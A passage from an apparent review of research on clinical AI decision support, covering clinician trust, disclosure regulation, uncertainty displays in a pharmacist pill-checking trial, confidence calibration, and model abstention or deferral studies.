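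Researchers rarely collect the data needed to settle these questions. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust. Forty-one of those used self-reported ratings, and only six checked whether trust matched the AI's actual performance. Twenty-eight of the 57 reported higher trust or willingness to use the system, but it is unclear whether this was good for patients.

### What keeps clinicians using a tool

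Clinicians who use a tool every day give other reasons for trusting it. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States who had used TREWS, a machine learning system that warns of sepsis, for at least six months. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done, but this didn't put them off. One physician thought that knowing "this is a machine learning tool and it does data mining" would be enough.

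The clinicians had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients. It was also better than the old alert, which kept flagging patients after a doctor had ruled out sepsis. Some used it because a colleague or head of department recommended it, and others wanted to know whether the developers had tested it on patients like theirs. They valued being able to question the developers and have the alerts adjusted. They also felt that the diagnosis remained theirs, and they followed their own judgment when they disagreed with the system.

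Use of TREWS remained high. Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, whereas Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45% for most such systems. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Evidently, clinicians may keep using a tool even when most of its alerts are false, if it improves on what they had before and false alerts are easy to dismiss.

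The hospital dealt with uncertainty partly by delaying alerts. At the clinicians' request, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting them, so that they could check the warning at the bedside. Earlier warnings would leave more time for treatment but give clinicians no visible sign to check. When asked what would persuade them to act on such warnings, the clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient had sepsis. A well-calibrated certainty score might be more useful for these early warnings than for alerts that clinicians can quickly verify, but we can't tell from Henry and colleagues' interviews.

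Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 17 nurses, physicians and other prescribers about a live system called CONCERN. The system uses nurses' notes and records to estimate whether a hospital patient is deteriorating, and shows the result as a green, yellow or red circle. No participant asked for a certainty score or any other measure of accuracy, but when the interviewers raised the subject, participants said that one would be helpful. Schwartz and colleagues contrast this with the Toronto clinicians, who had wanted a certainty score, and suggest that the difference may arise because the Toronto clinicians were imagining a tool, while the CONCERN participants were using one.

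CONCERN's users mostly judged its accuracy by comparing the colour with their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when the two agreed, as the Danish psychologists had, and less when they didn't. This is a poor test, because a warning is most useful when a clinician has missed something and would disagree with it. Some users got around this by treating the colour as one piece of information among many and looking again at any patient it flagged. But some nurses had changed or would change how they wrote their records so that the colour would match their own view, which could make the agreement meaningless. The participants also knew that their interviewer was on the CONCERN team, so they may have held back criticism.

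Trust also depends on how sick the patient is. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, the survey of 57 acute care clinicians, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for a critically ill one. Similarly, the physicians in Kim and colleagues' study were more wary about prescribing than about referring. A certainty display that satisfies clinicians in routine cases may do little to raise trust in an emergency, when they have the least time to read it.

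Of the 22 respondents who had used AI in their work, 12 named poor training as a barrier to adoption, 12 named lack of trust, and seven named disruption to their work. Among all respondents, 91% considered it important that a tool not disrupt their work, more than chose any other listed feature. In follow-up interviews with 11 clinicians, eight preferred a mock alert that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. The alerts also differed in other ways, so the wording may not be the only reason for this preference.

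None of these studies tested whether an uncertainty display makes clinicians keep using a tool. Duan and colleagues measured trust over a few dozen images, as did Rezaeian and colleagues. The interviews about TREWS and CONCERN did not compare versions with and without an uncertainty display. The claim that showing uncertainty improves adoption is therefore an inference from short-term ratings. Only 11 of the 140 studies in Strong and colleagues' review focused on implementation.

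A hospital could test whether showing uncertainty raises adoption by giving half its wards a sepsis alert with a certainty score and the other half the same alert without one, then comparing how often staff respond after six months or a year. It should count responses to correct and false alerts separately, because a score that only led staff to act on more false alerts would appear to improve adoption while making care worse.

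### What makers must tell users

Most existing disclosure rules concern the tool as a whole, not the uncertainty of its prediction for a particular patient. In the United States, a federal rule from December 2023 covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified health record software. According to Healthcare Dive, developers must let a limited set of users see what a tool is for, how to use it, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it. Officials call this information a "model card", and a nurse outside that set of users might never see it.

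The US government has proposed to remove the model card requirements entirely. The proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), was published on December 29, 2025, and took public comments until February 27, 2026. It was still a proposal in August 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the requirements would end on the day the government publishes a final rule. Another law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, gives the agency's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Kim and colleagues' null result is not strong evidence for the first reason, because they measured physicians' opinions of a tool, not whether the information helped anyone avoid a bad tool.

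The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates software that counts as a medical device, published draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. MedTech Dive reports that the draft covers how developers should address transparency and bias. The agency still planned a final version in spring 2026, and its agenda puts the document on the "B-list" of lower priorities. FDA guidance is a nonbinding recommendation.

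The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. As Strong and colleagues note, makers must design these so that people can monitor them and intervene. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the instructions for use to state the system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, a maker could probably meet the accuracy requirement with overall figures in the manual, without showing doctors on screen how uncertain a prediction is for a particular patient.

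## Does showing uncertainty lead to better decisions?

Researchers have seldom directly tested whether showing uncertainty leads to better decisions. Of the 45 studies of clinicians that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two examined what happens when clinicians see how certain the AI is. Several small experiments, which the review excluded because they had fewer than 30 participants, add to the evidence. The most detailed results come from a trial with pharmacists, which a team led from the University of Michigan described in separate papers on decisions, trust and eye movements.

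### Checking pills with and without a histogram

Before a pharmacy hands over a prescription, a pharmacist checks that the bottle contains the right pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists did this on a computer by comparing a photograph of the filled bottle with a reference image. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from a neural network.

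Half of the pharmacists, chosen at random, saw only a tick or a cross for each of the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. Four ticks meant the advice was "accept", and anything else meant "reject". The other half also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities, which the network produced by Monte Carlo dropout. A single green peak meant the 50 runs agreed, and a flat spread of colours meant they did not. The team added the histogram because pharmacists in earlier focus groups had wanted to see the probabilities.

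The network normally identifies more than 98% of pills correctly. The researchers chose harder cases, so that its advice was right for only 82 of the 100 bottles, and 24 of the bottles contained the wrong drug. Lester and colleagues give the accuracy as 79%, because in three of the 82 cases the network misidentified a wrong pill but still rightly advised rejecting it. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision. The figures for decisions without help cover all bottles with the right drug or all bottles with the wrong drug, because the pharmacists saw no advice.

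| What the AI advised | Cases | No help | Plain advice | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a right drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a right drug (bad advice) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Reject a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept a wrong drug (bad advice) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All cases | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Plain advice gave the highest overall accuracy. Lester and colleagues nevertheless prefer the histogram, because giving a patient the wrong drug is worse than checking a bottle twice. They emphasise that it protected pharmacists when the AI accepted a wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the comparison is between 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. According to Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information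 on Pharmacists’ Trust*, the histogram also showed high certainty in both cases, so it gave no warning.

The other rows have more data. Their percentages imply that the histogram group caught about 342 of 360 wrong drugs, while the plain-advice group caught about 326. The histogram group also rejected about 86 of 1,140 right drugs, compared with about 52 in the plain-advice group. It caught about 16 more errors and made about 34 more unnecessary rejections.

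Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, can show whether the histogram helped pharmacists tell right drugs from wrong ones or only made them readier to reject. The usual measure of telling them apart is:

- d′ = z(share of wrong drugs rejected) − z(share of right drugs rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. A pharmacist who rejected both kinds of drug equally often would score 0. For the totals above, the formula gives about 2.5 without help, 3.0 with plain advice and 3.1 with the histogram. The AI's advice helped pharmacists tell the drugs apart, but adding the histogram hardly improved on it and mostly changed how readily they pressed "reject".

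The extra caution did not closely follow the uncertainty shown on the screen. Whenever the AI accepted a correct drug, the histogram was a solid green bar, yet pharmacists who saw that bar rejected 5.9% of these bottles, compared with 0.8% in the plain-advice group. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong. Alternatively, this group may have been more cautious to begin with. Each group had only 15 people, and Lester and colleagues do not report the two groups' unaided results separately.

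Wrong drugs are also much rarer in a pharmacy than in this trial. Suppose that 15 of every 1,000 bottles contain the wrong drug, about the rate of dispensing errors that Lester and colleagues cite, and that the AI's advice is always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, those with the histogram would reject about 50 more right drugs per 1,000 bottles and catch 0.6 more wrong ones, or roughly 80 unnecessary rejections for each additional error caught. The real ratio could be lower, because pharmacists would probably reject fewer bottles if they knew that errors were rare. But the two-to-one ratio in the trial depends on a quarter of the bottles containing the wrong drug.

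### Faster decisions and longer looks

Pharmacists who saw the histogram decided faster than those who saw plain advice in all four situations, by an average of 0.3 to 1.9 seconds. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, for example, they took 5.4 seconds and the plain-advice group took 6.3. Both groups were slowest when the AI wrongly rejected the correct drug, taking 7.6 seconds with the histogram and 9.3 with plain advice.

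The eye-tracking results seem to contradict this. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) used webcams to record where the same 30 pharmacists looked. The pharmacists looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds with the histogram, compared with 0.80 seconds both with plain advice and without help. Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer looks as extra mental effort and recommend leaving the histogram out, although another paper on the same pharmacists recommends it.

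Both measurements can be right, because Lester and colleagues timed the whole decision, while Tsai and colleagues timed how long the eyes rested on one picture. The median times for every picture and chart in the histogram group add up to only about 1.9 seconds, but the average decision took five seconds or more. The rest of the time included moving the eyes, thinking and reaching for the button. Pharmacists could easily have spent an extra 0.12 seconds looking at the pills and saved a second elsewhere.

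The order in which pharmacists looked at the information may help explain how the histogram affected their decisions. In half of the trials with a histogram, they looked at it last. With plain advice, they most often looked last at the photograph of the pills. A solid green bar may have allowed them to stop deliberating, and one participant said that it made the decision easier. Another reported slowing down as soon as the plot turned red and yellow.

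Differences between the two groups of pharmacists, rather than the histogram, may also explain the difference in speed. The pharmacists who saw the histogram were 36 years old on average, and the others were 43. Only one pharmacist in the histogram group had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. Tsai and colleagues' comparison of the two displays has the same weakness. Tsai and colleagues also found that pharmacists looked at the filled bottle for longer when the advice was bad (1.30 seconds against 0.81), which could mean that the pharmacists noticed a problem or that those pills were harder to identify.

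### Trust moved differently from decisions

After each case with AI help, the pharmacists learned whether their decision had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. Kim and colleagues report average trust of 76.9 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. By the last case, trust was higher in the histogram group (p = 0.04), but that p-value comes from a one-sided test for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

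Trust also rose and fell more sharply when the AI showed a histogram. It dropped further when the AI accepted a wrong drug with high certainty than when it made the same mistake without a histogram. This supports the worry that people lose more trust in a tool after a confident error than after one shown without a level of certainty, although again there were only two such cases.

When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists given plain advice and fell among those shown the histogram. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the plots themselves, because 16 of the 22 showed mixed colours. Yet the histogram group made the right decision in 96.1% of these cases, its highest rate in any situation. A researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the histogram was failing in these cases.

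The timing of advice also affects trust. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested 50 pharmacists with a version of the AI that showed advice only when it disagreed with a decision the pharmacist had already made. When the AI wrongly objected to a correct drug, trust fell about two points more than when the same bad advice was on the screen from the start.

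### Better reliance without better accuracy

In the cases the researchers had picked, the pharmacists were better judges of pills than the AI was. Showing the model's confidence might be more useful where the model is the better judge. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* with 72 people recruited online. The participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, each time making their own guess before choosing between it and the model's. They earned five cents for a right final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

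Some participants also saw the model's confidence, as a message that its prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people. Zhang and colleagues checked that these numbers matched the model's actual accuracy, and they picked equal numbers of cases from each confidence level between 50% and 100%.

The display made people's reliance on the model depend more on its confidence, as the display's designers would hope. When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who could see it adopted the model's answer more often than those who could not. Below 80%, there was little difference. Without the display, participants adopted the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern was the same when participants had to decide whether to hand over the case before seeing the model's answer.

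However, showing the model's confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of participants' final answers. Participants alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons. When the model's confidence was high, participants already agreed with it most of the time, so there were few wrong answers to correct. When its confidence was low, participants were also likely to be wrong, so keeping their own answers did not help. Unlike these participants, the invented clinician in the 100-patient example was as good at the model's difficult cases as at its easy ones, and so gained from seeing its confidence.

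To give some participants an advantage, the researchers trained a second model without data on marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and told these participants that only they could see it. This made no significant difference to the value of the confidence display, perhaps because the second model was nearly as accurate as the first. In a smaller experiment, nine people saw which facts had contributed to each prediction, but not the model's confidence. They adopted the model's answers about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high.

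Zhang and colleagues had only nine participants for each of the eight versions of their task, so they could have missed a small gain in accuracy. The participants were also not experts. In cases where the model is weak, a radiologist who knows a patient's history may have much more to contribute than someone guessing a stranger's income.

### Doctors and high confidence

One experiment with doctors tested BiTNet, a tool that reads ultrasound images of the liver and bile ducts. The tool suggests one of 14 abnormalities or a normal result, and shows its confidence, its three most likely answers, a map of the image area that influenced the result and its estimate of the viewing angle. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, analysed the answers of 11 doctors at a Thai university hospital, from general practitioners to specialist radiologists. Each doctor diagnosed the same 150 images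 with and without the tool, four weeks apart.

The tool as a whole raised doctors' odds of a correct diagnosis to 3.3 times what they were without it. But when its top suggestion was wrong, doctors' odds of giving that same wrong diagnosis were 3.9 times as high with the tool as without it. Wiratchawa and colleagues found no clear sign that experience protected doctors from this.

Doctors also agreed with the tool more often when its confidence was above 50%, with odds 2.9 times as high as for less confident suggestions. If they agreed with half of the less confident suggestions, they would agree with about three quarters of the confident ones. Wiratchawa and colleagues conclude that displayed confidence influenced the doctors, but their analysis cannot show this because every doctor who used the tool saw its confidence, leaving no comparison with a version that hid it. The model was probably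 more confident about easy images, and doctors would have diagnosed many of those the same way without the tool.

The researchers also rank confidence as the most influential part of the screen because it has the smallest p-value. A correct attention map had a larger estimated effect, at 13 times the odds, but the reported uncertainty range for that estimate is 2.9 to 3.8. An estimate must fall within its own range, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

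The two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review were designed to test certainty. In one, clinicians looked for signs of a heart attack in electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Their performance improved overall when they saw how certain the algorithm was, but it fell when the algorithm was highly certain. Jackson and colleagues suggest automation bias as a possible cause. In the other study, which used chest X-rays, an explanation of the AI's advice helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's certainty was low, perhaps because only experts knew enough to check the explanation.

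### How much a confident answer should count

High confidence can mislead even when it is perfectly calibrated, because a clinician needs it most when they disagree with the model. The number on the screen describes all the answers that the model gives with that confidence, including the many with which the clinician agrees. Among the disagreements, the model is right less often. For a yes-or-no question, and if the clinician and the model make independent mistakes, the calculation is:

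- chance that the model is right when the two disagree = m × (1 − c) ÷ [m × (1 − c) + c × (1 − m)]

Here m is the model's confidence and c is the clinician's chance of being right. For a clinician who is right 80% of the time, it gives these results:

| Confidence on the screen | Chance that the model is right when the clinician disagrees |
|---|---|
| 95% | 83% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% |

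When a clinician disagrees with an answer marked "95%", the answer is therefore wrong about one time in six, though the clinician might expect one in twenty. Following it is still the better choice. Over 1,000 answers marked "95%", a clinician who always deferred to the model would correct 190 of their own mistakes and abandon 40 right answers. In those 40 cases, the clinician is persuaded by a confident error, which even an ideal user of a calibrated model could not avoid without more information about the patient.

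When a model is overconfident, showing its confidence can lead clinicians to follow it even though they would do better without it. If the answers marked "95%" were right only 75% of the time, the same clinician would correct 150 mistakes but abandon 200 right answers.

Some doctors seem to weigh advice in roughly this way. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists diagnose growths in 504 videos of real colonoscopies, with and without AI advice. The endoscopists followed the advice more when it was right than when it was wrong. They weighed it against their own opinion according to how reliable each seemed in that case. Endoscopists with AI advice outperformed both endoscopists alone and the AI alone.

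Radiologists have done less well. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists an AI's probabilities for findings on chest X-rays and compared their judgments with the ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading. The probabilities did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. Jackson and colleagues cite a study by Yu and others in which AI advice did not improve clinicians' diagnoses of chest X-rays either.

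### When both are unsure about the same cases

The overlap between a person's mistakes and a model's, which the radiologists ignored, also limits how much any display can achieve. If the two disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and good advice can help the person choose. If both are wrong, they have given the same answer, and confidence in that answer cannot lead the person to the right one. The table uses the accuracies from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 65% for the person and 75% for the model, with two invented degrees of overlap.

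| Out of 100 cases | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48.75 | 60 |
| Only the model right | 26.25 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 16.25 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 8.75 | 20 |
| Right if the person always follows the model | 75 | 75 |
| Right if the person always picks the better answer | 91.25 | 80 |

If a person and the model make independent mistakes, someone who always knew which one to follow could get 16 more cases right than someone who always followed the model. If their mistakes overlap, the gain would be only five cases, and a confidence score is far from a perfect guide to which one to follow. Overlap is likely in medicine because blurred scans are hard for both doctors and models, and because a model trained on doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes.

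A hospital could estimate the overlap before buying a display by comparing the model's answers with those its own doctors gave without help, on past cases with confirmed diagnoses. If the doctors and the model are wrong about the same patients, telling doctors when to prefer their own opinion would help little. The hospital could not estimate the overlap from overall accuracy alone, because the accuracy figures are the same in both columns of the table.

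### When users misjudge themselves

People who overrate their own accuracy will reject good advice, however well the model states its confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After they saw its answer, their accuracy rose, but only to 49.8%. Each extra point of confidence in their own first answer reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%. After they also saw explanations, their accuracy was almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but their confidence had increased. Presumably most of them would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI every time.

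It makes sense for people to give their own opinion more weight when they feel sure, if they are more likely to be right when they feel that way. Sometimes they are. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants were more often right when they felt more confident, with a correlation of 0.48 within individuals. In the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, clinicians with less confidence in themselves switched to the AI's recommendation more readily, and those with more confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Confidence thus gave clinicians some protection against bad advice, but the same reluctance to switch would also make them miss good advice.

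### Why calibration may not be enough

Suppose that a doctor combines a perfectly calibrated model's score with their own suspicion, and that patients who worry the doctor more are in fact more often ill. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even then, in some situations, no doctor who reads a higher score as a stronger reason to act can make the best decisions.

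In an invented example of how this happens, a model gives 100 patients with stomach pain a 40% probability of appendicitis and another 100 a 60% probability. Exactly 40 patients in the first group and 60 in the second have appendicitis. A surgeon examines all 200 patients and suspects appendicitis in some of them.

| | Model's score: 40% | Model's score: 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon not suspicious | 22 of 80 have it (27.5%) | 30 of 50 have it (60%) |
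| Surgeon suspicious | 18 of 20 have it (90%) | 30 of 50 have it (60%) |

Among the patients whom the surgeon suspects have appendicitis, those with a score of 40% are more likely to have it than those with a score of 60%. The model may rely on a blood marker that drops in the most advanced cases, which the surgeon recognises by touch. If surgery is worthwhile only above a 70% probability, the surgeon should operate on the suspected patients who score 40% and not on those who score 60%. But a sensible surgeon would take a higher score as a stronger reason to operate. That surgeon would operate on both groups, on neither, or only on those who score 60%, and each of these choices treats some patients wrongly.

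The model's numbers are correct across all patients with the same score but wrong within the group that the surgeon suspects. An ordinary calibration check would miss this problem because it doesn't include the surgeon's opinion. The model's developer can't rule the problem out just by making the most of the data either, because the surgeon may know something that the data don't contain.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose adjusting the model's confidence to account for the user's own. The doctor first rates the likelihood of the disease, for example as low, medium or high. The developer then recalibrates the model separately for each rating, using past cases where both the doctor's rating and the outcome are known. In the example, the surgeon who suspected appendicitis would see 90% instead of the model's original 40%. A higher number would then always mean a higher risk,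 so the surgeon could be readier to operate as the number rises.

This requires doctors to give an opinion on every patient before they see the model's, and someone has to collect enough outcomes at each level of confidence. Junior doctors and consultants may also mean different things by "high" confidence, so a hospital might need separate data for each group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez give formulas for the number of cases required, which grows with the number of levels and the precision the developer wants.

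The first evidence for the idea came from existing data on 471 people who judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and incomes with AI advice. In all four tasks, people did better with the AI than alone. They also did better than the AI by itself in only one task, the city photographs, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with their own. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution about the conclusion.

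They then ran an experiment to separate the effect of the fit from that of the task. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 participants played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was calibrated by design. The researchers controlled which 21 cards participants saw so that participants' impressions would fit the AI's confidence well or badly.

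Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the groups with a good fit ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the group with a poor fit. The researchers also tried to repair the poor fit by using data from 302 other players to recalibrate the AI's confidence for each level of player confidence. This reduced the worst mismatch from 0.20 to 0.12, but it improved players' choices by only about two percentage points. Even that improvement was uncertain for players whose first guess had been poor.

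Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from more data and finer levels of confidence. The repair is better evidence of what a developer could achieve than the comparison between groups. The groups with a good fit had also seen different cards. The analysis compared players by whether their first guess was right, but it may not have removed every effect of those cards. In the repair, players saw the same kind of cards as before and only the AI's number changed, as it would if a hospital recalibrated a model to its doctors.

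## What happens when a model declines to answer?

Software can hide a model's doubtful predictions instead of showing how doubtful they are, which researchers call abstention, selective prediction or deferral. The Toronto clinicians who wanted alerts only when the model was very sure had proposed a version of this. Clinicians can't follow wrong advice they never see, but they still have to decide about the patients the model leaves out. In the main experiment on abstention, clinicians who were told that the model had deferred missed more of the treatments patients needed than they did with no AI.

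### Coverage and errors

To make a model abstain, a developer first gives each prediction a reliability score. This can be the model's own confidence or another estimate, such as the spread of an ensemble. The developer then sets a threshold. The software shows the predictions that score above it, hides the rest, and tells the user that it has hidden them. Two numbers describe the result:

- coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases
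- error rate on answered cases = wrong answers shown ÷ cases answered

Raising the confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer usually lowers both the share of patients it answers for and the error rate among those answers. Suppose a calibrated model makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients. Its confidence is 95% for 500 of them (25 mistakes), 85% for 200 (30 mistakes), 70% for 200 (60 mistakes) and 55% for 100 (45 mistakes). The clinician follows every answer the model gives and diagnoses the other patients alone, with 70% accuracy.

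| Show answers with confidence above | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Error rate on answered cases | Right answers hidden | Mistakes after the clinician decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (show everything) | 100% | 160 | 16.0% | 0 | 160 |
| 60% | 90% | 115 | 12.8% | 55 | 145 |
| 80% | 70% | 55 | 7.9% | 195 | 145 |
| 90% | 50% | 25 | 5.0% | 365 | 175 |

The strictest threshold has the lowest error rate on the cases the model answers but the most mistakes overall, because it leaves the clinician to diagnose 200 patients for whom the model's withheld answers were right 85% of the time. A hospital that compared products only by their error rate on answered cases would pick the row of the table with the most total mistakes.

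Published accuracy figures often omit coverage, the share of cases a model answers. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of AI eye screening for people with diabetes, found that the studies it reviewed lacked data on images the AI could not grade. It cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies had excluded such images from their results. A system that grades 80% of images, and grades 95% of those correctly, gives a correct result for only 76% of all images.

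An abstention threshold, like a conformal cut-off, may need resetting in a new hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system needed a new threshold for telling suspicious scans from normal ones when it ran at 12 British sites.

### Learning when to hand over

In the table, abstention helps only for patients on whom the clinician is more accurate than the model. A developer cannot identify those patients from the model's confidence alone. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), a system from Google DeepMind and Google Research that also takes the clinician's accuracy into account.

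CoDoC works alongside an existing model and needs three facts about each past case: the model's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's reading, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. A few hundred cases are typically enough. CoDoC uses them to learn how the model's accuracy compares with the clinicians' at different scores. For a new patient, it accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and passes the case to a clinician when the score is in the middle, where clinicians did better on the past cases. If the clinicians had been no better than the model even on its hardest cases, CoDoC could learn to pass on very few, whereas a fixed threshold would keep sending them patients whom the model diagnoses better.

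On a large set of old British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with common clinical workflows, without missing any more cancers. In simulations where the AI decided some cases alone, clinicians had two thirds fewer cases to read. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical because it used only historic data. No clinician received a case that CoDoC had passed on. The results therefore depend on an assumption common to most simulations of this kind, that people judge a deferred case exactly as they would have without the AI.

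### What clinicians do after a deferral

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. Most were hospital physicians, and about a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine written cases, drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD, and a patient can have more than one. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was, then chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) or steroids.

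The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model trained by Jabbour and colleagues scored each cause from 0 to 100. About half of the clinicians (125), chosen at random, saw every score. For the other 134, the software replaced the scores most likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you", while the patient's other scores usually stayed on the screen. These clinicians had to pick the correct meaning of a deferral from a list before they could begin. The correct answer was that the model may or may not believe the patient has the condition, and that the clinician should make their own assessment.

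The table covers only the conditions for which the model was mostly wrong. The brackets hold 95% intervals.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

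Wrong predictions did considerable harm, and withholding them undid most of that harm for diagnoses but less of it for treatments. Compared with having no AI, clinicians who saw the deferral message still missed 18% more diagnoses (46% instead of 39%) and 35% more of the treatments patients needed (42% instead of 31%). The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance.

The two right-hand columns show that hiding the software's wrong predictions reduced only unneeded treatments, which returned to the level without AI. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments as when the software showed those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that reducing unneeded treatments may be less valuable than reducing missed ones, since failing to treat respiratory failure can do more harm than treating it unnecessarily.

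The intervals are wide because the results come from only 28 predictions about 23 patients, and some patients were much harder to diagnose than others. The comparisons between columns are more reliable than the individual percentages because the analysis accounts for differences between clinicians and between patients. The drop in correct treatment decisions from 62% to 50% is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but the evidence for the rise in missed treatments is weaker (p < 0.05). Jabbour and colleagues compared each kind of AI help only with no AI, so they did not establish that the difference between 55% and 50% is real.

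Tiredness might explain some of the later mistakes, because the cases without AI always came first, but it can't be the main cause. When the software showed predictions that were mostly right, the same clinicians made better treatment decisions in the later cases than in the early ones (83% correct against 76%).

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took "defers to you" to mean that the model had found nothing, despite the question at the start. Others may have given more weight to the causes with a visible score because these came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure may treat only the pneumonia. Clinicians may also need practice with a tool that sometimes gives no answer. Among the 181 who had never used decision support at work, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher after a deferral than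 without AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

### Abstention with the answers known

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' confirmed diagnoses to choose which of the model's 135 predictions to hide. They chose 28, of which only about 10% were correct, and included those few correct ones to imitate the mistakes of a real system. Clinicians always saw the other 107, of which 91% were correct.

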